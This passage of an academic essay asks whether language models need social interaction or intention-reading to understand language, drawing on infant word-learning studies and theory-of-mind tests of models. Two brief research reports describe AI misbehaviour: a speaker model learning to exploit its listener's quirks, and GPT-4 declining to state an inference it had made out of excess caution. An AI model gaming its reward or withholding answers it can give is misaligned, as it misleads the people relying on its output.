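| Tseltal infants | speech addressed to them | close contact with their mothers, and a view of people talking to one another |
| Two-year-olds who overheard a new word | being spoken to while they learned it | sight of the object and the speakers, and two years of ordinary conversation |
| Autistic children with little joint attention | visible sharing of attention | people who talked to them, and sight of what was going on |
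| Children who learned a language from screens | a partner who used that language | moving pictures to go with the words, and usually a second language learned from family |
| A base model trained only on text | all of the above | text, including written records of other people's conversations |

The Tseltal infants are the best evidence that infants can learn language from speech that isn't addressed to them. An infant on her mother's back hears a loud greeting, sees who is coming up the path and hears the reply. No adult is following her interests, but she has nearly everything else an observer could use to work out what a greeting means.

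The children who learned from screens come closest to learning without a partner. Researchers do not yet know whether a child could learn a first language from screens alone. Stella spoke English before she spoke Swedish, but Swedish-speaking adults had talked to her since she was born. The cases of two children described by Ervin-Tripp, who had television but no spoken conversation at home, suggest that at least some children can't learn a first language this way.

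### Training models to make themselves understood

Pretraining does not give a language model the goal of communicating with anyone. Stöpler and colleagues object to this, and ran an experiment that tried to add such a goal. One language model plays a child learning to speak, and another plays a competent adult listener. The speaker receives a passage and writes a summary of it. The listener then uses the summary to answer a question about the passage, without seeing the passage. Only the speaker is trained, and it gets a higher reward when the listener's answer is better.

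Without a further rule, the speaker could give the listener all the information just by copying out the whole passage. People don't do this because talking takes effort, so Stöpler and colleagues made length costly:

score = (1 − λ) × R − λ × (length of summary ÷ length of passage)

R measures how closely the listener's answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much brevity counts. Suppose a full summary is half as long as the passage and gives an R of 0.8, while a clipped one is a fifth as long and gives an R of 0.6. The full summary scores higher when λ is 0.1 (0.67 to 0.52), but the clipped one scores higher when λ is 0.5 (0.20 to 0.15).

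Before training anything, the researchers checked whether the reward could teach grammar. When they scrambled the words of the passages or deleted parts of them, the listener's answers became steadily worse, so a speaker that wrote garbled sentences would get a lower reward. But when they removed only small words, such as "the" and "of", the answers were hardly worse.

They then tried to train a speaker almost from scratch. It first learned to predict 70 million tokens of web text, then alternated between prediction and the summary game. The reward didn't rise in any of four attempts, and the speaker's output soon turned into nonsense.

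A speaker that had already been fully pretrained did learn from the game. With no penalty for length, its reward rose, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a high penalty for length, it began to write in a telegraphic style, dropping small words rather as toddlers do. This effect was much weaker when the penalty was instead for summaries to which the listener assigned low probability. The speaker's grammar did not improve in any version, either in its summaries or on BLiMP, the grammar test that BabyLM also uses.

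So the reward changed how the model used language without teaching it any more grammar. This is a weak test of whether interaction helps, because the speaker was a small model that scored close to chance on BLiMP before the game began, the game lasted only 240 training steps, and the listener could not ask what the speaker meant. Stöpler and colleagues also measured grammar rather than understanding. The failure when training from scratch is more informative, because it shows that rewarding a learner for being understood helps little if it can't yet say anything understandable. Infants may avoid this problem because their parents respond to babble and guess what they want.

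In other experiments, a speaker model describes one picture so that a listener model can choose it from several. These games connect words to something outside language, which the summary game doesn't do. But if both models learn at once, their words tend to drift from their ordinary meanings. They could both use "dog" for cats, and the listener would still choose the right picture every time. Keeping the listener fixed prevents most of this, though the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks. So a learner can pick up a community's language by communicating successfully only if its partner already speaks that language and insists on it, as a child's family does.

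### Applying the three questions

Base models lack live interaction entirely. Chatbots are a less clear case. Training on human preferences is a kind of social feedback, though the person who ranks two answers is usually not trying to learn something from them or get something done. Chatbots also hold conversations with users and can correct a misunderstanding when a user points it out, but the model learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless the developers later train on it. A user can also send a chatbot a photograph and discuss what is in it. Whether this is joint attention, in which each is aware of the other's attention, is as disputed as whether language models understand.

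Children can learn some words from speech addressed to other people, and a few minutes of direct speech an hour are enough for them to reach normal early milestones. Some autistic children learn to speak well with few signs of joint attention. But nobody is known to have learned a first language with no social life at all, so the human evidence doesn't cover a case like a base model's.

The third question has no good answer yet. An experiment like Stöpler and colleagues' could provide one, but theirs was too small and measured the wrong thing for this purpose. A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same conversations. One copy would take part and earn a reward when its partner understood, while the other would only predict the transcripts. If both did equally well on new inferences and new hints, it would mean that transcripts preserve the useful part of conversation.

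Until then, we have to ask what interaction does for a child and whether a model needs the same help. A live person keeps an infant interested, which may explain much of the Mandarin result. Pretraining doesn't depend on interest, because every token the model predicts contributes to the loss. A person who follows the child's gaze also narrows down what a new word refers to. A model trained only on text has no scene to search for the referent, but pictures paired with words can supply one without a partner, as Vong and colleagues' network showed for common nouns. Neither function of interaction gives the argument from child development much support, because the model either doesn't have the child's difficulty or can overcome it in another way.

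A partner also shows a child whether she has been understood. A child who says "up" and is handed a cup learns that her listener misunderstood her. Text contains many records of such misunderstandings between other people, but during pretraining none of them is about anything the model was trying to say. This feedback matters much more for recovery of intent than for competence or reference, and it is the strongest argument for critics who appeal to children's conversations.

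## Is reading a speaker's intentions necessary?

A child who says "up" and is handed a cup can learn from the mistake only if she has some idea of what her listener thought she wanted. Michael Tomasello thinks children need the same skill to learn words. On his account, when an adult says an unfamiliar word, the child works out what the adult is trying to draw her attention to and takes the word to be about that. *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions* (Tomasello and Akhtar, 1995) contrasts this account with the view that children start with assumptions about words, such as that a new word names a whole object.

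Critics of language models can use this account to argue that children learn what words mean by reading intentions, while models only register which words occur together. The argument works only if children depend on intention-reading and models lack it.

### Where the speaker is looking

If children linked each new word with whatever they were looking at, they would make a mistake whenever a parent talked about something else. *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (Baldwin, 1993) tested whether infants do this, with 48 infants aged 14 to 19 months. An experimenter looked at an unfamiliar toy and named it while the infant was looking either at the same toy or at a different one. Afterwards, half the infants heard a question such as "Where's the peri?" The other half heard "Where's the one you like?", to check whether infants were just choosing a favourite.

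Infants of 18 and 19 months took the word to be the name of the toy the experimenter had looked at, even if they themselves had been looking at the other one. Younger infants did not, and the youngest, at 14 and 15 months, didn't reliably learn the word even when they and the experimenter were looking at the same toy. Tomasello and Akhtar describe a harder version, in which the experimenter said the word while looking into a bucket, and the child saw a different toy before seeing the one inside. Children still took the word to be the name of the toy in the bucket.

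If Baldwin divided the infants evenly, only about eight at each age answered the question about the peri. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* also gives a later age. It summarizes the early research as showing that children under two learn a name only for something they are already looking at. But in both accounts, two-year-olds can use the speaker's gaze to correct for looking at something else themselves.

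### The search for the toma

A child could use gaze without thinking about intentions, by looking where the adult looks and linking the word with whatever is there. Tomasello and Barton (1994), in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts*, designed a task in which this strategy would fail. An adult told 24-month-olds, "Let's find the gazzer." She then either found the right object at once or first picked up two others and rejected them with visible disappointment. When she found the right one, she looked delighted but said nothing. The children learned the word equally well either way, although in the longer search the first object they saw after hearing "gazzer" was the wrong one. Tomasello, Strosberg and Akhtar (1996), in *Eighteen-month-old children learn words in non-ostensive contexts*, got the same result with 48 children aged 18 months, with one rejected object instead of two.

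A child might still link the word with whichever object makes the adult smile. In a second experiment, with 60 children of the same age, Tomasello and colleagues therefore kept the object out of sight. The adult first played a finding game in which one unfamiliar toy was always in a toy barn. Then she said, "Let's find the toma", went to the barn and found it locked. After hearing the toy's name, these children didn't see it again until they were tested, but they picked it out as well as children who had watched her find it.

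This experiment is the strongest of the set for Tomasello's account, but it doesn't quite exclude association. When the adult says "toma" and walks to the barn, the barn could remind the child of the toy that is always inside, and she could link the word with the toy because she is now thinking of it. She would have to remember the toy, but not necessarily think about what the adult wants.

### Explaining the same behaviour by attention and memory

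Larissa Samuelson and Linda Smith (1998) proposed an explanation of this kind for another experiment by Tomasello's group. In the original experiment, two-year-olds played with four unfamiliar objects, one of them while the adult was away. The adult came back, looked towards all four and exclaimed that there was a "modi". The children chose the object that was new to her, apparently because they knew that people get excited about new things. Samuelson and Smith kept the adult present throughout but had everyone play with one object at a special table. Children chose that object just as often, although it was no newer to the adult than the others. The unusual setting had made the object more memorable, which seemed to be enough to explain the children's choice.

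Gil Diesendruck and colleagues (2004) replied that the children might have thought the adult moved to the special table for a reason. When an object ended up there by accident, children no longer favoured it. This result is hard to explain by attention alone, because an accident should make an object at least as memorable as a planned move does.

Bannard and Tomasello (2012), in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, found evidence that both sides are partly right. Thirty-two two-year-olds heard the name of an unfamiliar toy while playing with it, either from the adult playing with them or from a woman behind a screen who seemed to be on the telephone. The hidden woman watched by camera, so she said the name while the child was attending to the toy as reliably as the other adult did. The researchers then tested the children by asking them to point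 to the toy and by recording where they looked when they heard its name.

| Measure | Adult playing with the child said the name | Hidden woman said the name |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to the right toy | 64% | 48% |
| Looked at the right toy before hearing the name | 49% | 46% |
| Looked at the right toy after hearing the name | 55% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%. Hearing a word together with a toy was enough to make the children look at the toy when they heard the word again. But they treated the word as a way to ask for the toy only if someone had used it that way with them. Looking times did not differ reliably according to whether the visible adult said the name. This counts against a possible associationist reply, that pointing takes a stronger association than looking does, because a stronger association when the visible adult said the name should also have affected looking times.

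### Infants who know "banana" at six months

The most direct challenge to Tomasello comes from infants who seem too young to read intentions. In 2012, most psychologists thought that infants begin to see other people as having goals at around nine months, and that word learning starts after that. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, showed 33 infants pairs of pictures of a food and a body part, such as a banana and some hair, while a parent named one of them. An infant who knew neither word would be expected to score zero. The average score was 0.074, and 26 of the 33 infants scored above zero. The average was also above zero for the six- and seven-month-olds alone. Most parents had said their infant knew none of the 395 words on a checklist.

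Bergelson and Swingley think that either infants can grasp by six months what adults are referring to, or they can learn words before they have that ability. The experiment can't show which is right, but both possibilities contradict the claim that word learning has to wait for skills that appear after nine months.

How much the infants knew is less certain. *Early word comprehension in infants* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2015) repeated the finding with videos and new words in 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months. But *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* (Kartushina and Mayor, 2019) found no sign of comprehension in its main analysis of 50 infants, and an exploratory analysis found some only at eight to nine months. Kartushina and Mayor suspect that word frequency helps infants. Adults say "hair" to children about four times as often as "banana", so an infant might look at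 the more familiar thing on hearing the more familiar word. In the American experiment, the pairs with the largest gaps in frequency tended to produce the largest effects, though there were only eight pairs. Frequency alone did not explain where the older Norwegian infants looked, so they probably had weak links between words and things.

A defender of Tomasello can reply that a weak link isn't yet a word. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) define verbal reference as a three-way connection between a word, a thing and a mental representation of that thing, which lets people talk about what isn't there. They think it emerges around the first birthday. Bergelson and Swingley also found that performance on their test hardly changed between 6 and 13 months and then rose sharply at about 14 months, which they tentatively attribute to better knowledge of language and better social skills.

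Infants can probably start linking words with things without reading a speaker's intentions, and toddlers who can read those intentions learn words even when simple association would mislead them. This makes intention-reading very useful, but it doesn't show that a learner with a different source of information would fail without it.

### Understanding a speaker and meaning something oneself

"Models have no access to communicative intent" can mean that they can't work out what other people mean, or that they don't mean anything themselves. These are different abilities. A court interpreter who translates "I took the money" understands what the defendant means but isn't confessing. A one-year-old who points at a biscuit and looks at her father means something by it, although she can follow very few sentences.

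Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent. This definition requires only interpretation, so a machine that correctly worked out what every letter-writer wanted would satisfy it even if it never wrote back.

According to the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on her audience partly because they recognise that intention. A woman who tells a friend that the last bus has gone means it if she intends him to believe it partly because he sees that she wants him to. If she leaves a timetable where he might find it, he may come to believe the same thing, but she hasn't told him anything.

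*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text. That claim is about whether models mean anything by what they write. Even if it is correct, it gives no reason to think that models misunderstand what people write to them.

### Can models work out what people believe and want?

Jacob Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models infer writers' beliefs and goals to some extent, because this helps them predict the text. Researchers usually test this ability with tasks designed for people.

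The false-belief task is the best-known test of whether someone can track what another person believes. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Someone who tracks what Sally knows will expect her to look in the basket. Other tests concern implied meaning. In a hinting task, for example, a character remarks on how long and hot the drive was, and the reader has to say that the character would like a drink.

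*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several theory of mind tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, such as insulting a painting in front of the person who painted it. When asked whether the speaker had known who the painter was, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information. But when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or hadn't, it answered correctly. It had apparently made the inference but was too cautious to state it.

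Stories about Sally and Anne are all over the internet, so a model might pass the test by learning the pattern that if someone leaves and an object moves, the answer is the first place. Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that this is a real risk by changing a standard story, in which a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" and a person who can't see inside believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

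Michal Kosinski (2024) used controls to catch this shortcut. Each of his 40 tasks included a new false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the person knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to receive credit for a task. A model that guessed between two answers each time would do this once in 256 tries, and a model that always gave the false-belief answer would never do it. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

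These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 relied entirely on the form of the tests, but they don't show that it used the ability wherever it was relevant. In *SimpleToM*, Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) told models about a shopper who picks up a closed tin of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but when asked what people in such stories would do next, such as pay for the crisps, it was right only about half the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations behind current models, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

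### Watching the ability develop during training

The makers of OLMo 2 and Pythia, two open model families, publish copies from different stages of training, which developers of commercial models rarely do. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these copies in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to find out when the ability to track beliefs appears and what comes before it.

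In one of their stories, David puts some wine in the garage. Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David is out or while he watches. The last sentence breaks off before the place, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two possible endings:

score = log₂(p(garage) ÷ p(fridge))

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the score is 2. A positive score is correct if David missed the move, and a negative one if he saw it. The 192 passages mention each place equally often and vary which comes first and last, so a model can't succeed just by repeating the place mentioned last.

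Half the passages end with what David "thinks", and the other half with where he goes to get the wine. The table shows how often the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, favoured the original place, averaged over the copies from the main stage of pretraining. A perfect reader would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second.

| What David saw | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | "David goes to get the wine from the…" |
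|---|---|---|
| Marta moved the wine while he was out | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| He watched her move it | 49.7% | 21.9% |

What David saw made a difference of about 18 percentage points with the first wording and 8 with the second. The wording made a bigger difference, between 28 and 38 points. The model had apparently learned that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief. That is reasonable to learn from ordinary writing, because people seldom write that David thinks the wine is in the fridge if everyone knows it's there.

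The ability appeared late, and only in models that were both large and trained on a lot of text. After training on about 300 billion tokens, every Pythia model was still at chance, even the one with 12 billion weights. So was the smallest OLMo 2 model, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. By the end of the main training stage, OLMo 2 13B was slightly better than chance even on the hardest passages, where David missed the move and the word "thinks" didn't appear. Post-training improved its accuracy on these passages much further, but the misleading effect of "thinks" remained.

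Rivière and colleagues then checked whether the model had followed the story. It learned to report where the wine was at the start and at the end before it learned to predict where David would look, as one would expect if belief-tracking builds on knowing the facts. But when asked where Marta would look, it often favoured the garage if the sentence said what she "thinks", even though she had moved the wine herself. It made this mistake more often when David had a false belief. It also tended to wrongly name Marta as the person who first put the wine in the garage. Rewording the questions about who put the wine where, so that they differed by only one word, didn't help.

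The objection that models learn the form of the tests is partly right about OLMo 2 13B. The model was sensitive to what characters know, even after the researchers controlled for the order of the places, but it also relied on a verbal cue that led it to wrong answers. The study provides little evidence about larger commercial models, and it used only one kind of belief task. It shows that training on text prediction alone can produce some sensitivity to what characters know, though the model needed far more text than any person reads in a lifetime.

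### Do models mean anything by what they write?

A base model has only learned to predict other people's text. If it continues a letter with "Please send my refund", the best explanation is that a customer would have written this, not that the model wants money.

After training on rewards, a chatbot gives the kinds of answers it does partly because similar answers satisfied the people who rated them. If, as Millikan thinks, a state's purpose comes from the job such states have done in the past, then these answers have the purpose of satisfying readers. Agents, which are models that use tools to work on a task over many steps, provide more familiar evidence of purpose. If a coding agent can't find a file, it may search elsewhere, try to rebuild the file or ask the user where it is. It asks because the answer will help it to finish, and it stops asking once it has the file. We usually explain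 such behaviour in people by their goals.

There is also evidence that models plan what they will write. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of that word or replaced it with another, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to the new ending. This is a plan in the sense that a representation of the line's ending controls the words before it, but planning a rhyme needn't involve any thought of a reader.

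The case against starts from a model's ability to speak as anyone. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. Suppose the chatbot agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, it names something that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits. A person who says "I've thought of something" has normally chosen an object, but the chatbot may not have.

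This is strong evidence against an intention behind that sentence. It is weaker evidence against intentions in agents, whose earlier decisions leave traces in files and plans that constrain what they do next. A reasoning model can also write down its choice of object before the game begins and stick to it.

Critics also object that an agent's goals aren't its own, because developers and users supply them and can change them with a single sentence. But employees also take on other people's goals, and a receptionist who says the doctor is running late means it even if she is only doing her job. A better objection is that using words to pursue a goal isn't enough to mean something in Grice's sense. An agent might ask for the file because such questions tend to be followed by files, without representing the user as someone who will understand the question. Grice's conditions may be too strict,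 since toddlers may not meet them, but a critic can reasonably ask for some sign that the agent takes its listener's understanding into account.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have mental representations, but they are more cautious about whether models have intentions. They look for stable dispositions to act and find some promising signs in games, but conclude that the evidence is inconclusive. Their conclusion seems right for communicative intentions. We can reasonably attribute limited goals to a capable agent in the middle of a task, but the case that a base model means anything is very weak.

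### Training through communication

In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (2024), Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke propose training artificial agents in a way that involves both abilities from the start. In an announcement by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Beuls describes how children try to work out what the people they talk to intend, and gradually learn to understand and use the constructions of their language. The researchers want agents to learn the same way, by talking with partners about an environment they share.

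Jens Nevens and colleagues (2022), including both of them, built a learner of this kind. A tutor shows it a scene of coloured shapes and asks, "How many blocks are there?" The learner doesn't know the words, so the tutor gives the answer, three. The learner can already pick out shapes and colours and count them, so it looks for a combination of these operations that gives three. Counting the blocks gives three, but counting the red things might too. Later scenes with more red things than blocks rule out the wrong interpretation. After learning "How many spheres are there?" in the same way, the learner compares the two questions and extracts the pattern "How many … are there?", which it can fill with other words.

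This is a simple form of intention-reading, because the learner uses the answer, three, to work out what the tutor could have meant. But the researchers gave the learner the operations it needed from the start, and everything the tutor could ask was some combination of them. In real conversation, learners aren't given a list of the things people might mean.

According to the university's announcement, agents trained through communication need less data and are less prone to bias and to making things up. Nobody has shown this for anything like ordinary language. *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (Doumen, Schmalz and colleagues, 2024), a review that Beuls and Van Eecke co-wrote, covers 31 systems that learn to connect sentences with meanings. Many learned from artificial data, and many handled only simple sentences with one verb. A system that can discuss only blocks and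 spheres has few opportunities to make things up. The proposal is a good way to study what communication contributes to learning, but it is not yet an alternative to language models.

### The three questions for each ability

Models have some ability to recover what people mean. GPT-4 could already do it in many written stories, and OLMo 2 13B learned to do it unreliably, mainly from predicting text. A critic can still say that models do this less reliably than people, which is a claim about degree that researchers can test.

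There is also no clear human case of someone who can't read intentions at all. Autistic people aren't a clear case, because although early studies found that autistic children made less use of social cues when learning words, *How do Autistic and Neurotypical Children's Interests Influence their Accuracy* cites many later studies in which they used such cues successfully. People can, however, understand a good deal of language before they can reliably track false beliefs, which is a narrower ability. Most three-year-olds fail the usual spoken version of the Sally and Anne task, yet they talk all day and understand much of what they hear. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of the country's new sign language, with few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults did poorly on false-belief tests but improved over the next two years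 as they learned more of those signs, so language may help people learn to track false beliefs.

The effect of adding intention-reading to a model is largely unknown. Post-training improved OLMo 2 13B's performance on the hardest belief passages, but it also changed many other things about the model. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations and give one copy extra practice at identifying what each speaker wanted. If that copy improved only at interpreting hints and beliefs, intention-reading would be one part of understanding. If it also drew better inferences from contracts and weather reports, the result would support Tomasello's account with evidence from a very different kind of learner.

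Base models, at least, don't seem to have communicative intentions, but understanding a sentence doesn't depend on wanting to answer it. Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen (1983) described a woman who, after a stroke, lay awake in bed and hardly spoke. When she recovered about a month later, she said that she had been able to follow conversations but had had "nothing to say". She had communicative intentions when she learned language, though, so her case can't show whether a learner could do without them from the beginning.

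Giving a language model a plan to express can improve what it writes. In 2022, researchers at Meta built Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in private messages. One part of the system chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Expert players judged these messages better, and more consistent with Cicero's plans, than those of a version that wrote without the planned moves. The plan connected Cicero's proposals to what it was going to do, which fluency alone does not do. But the comparison didn't measure how well Cicero understood its opponents' messages.
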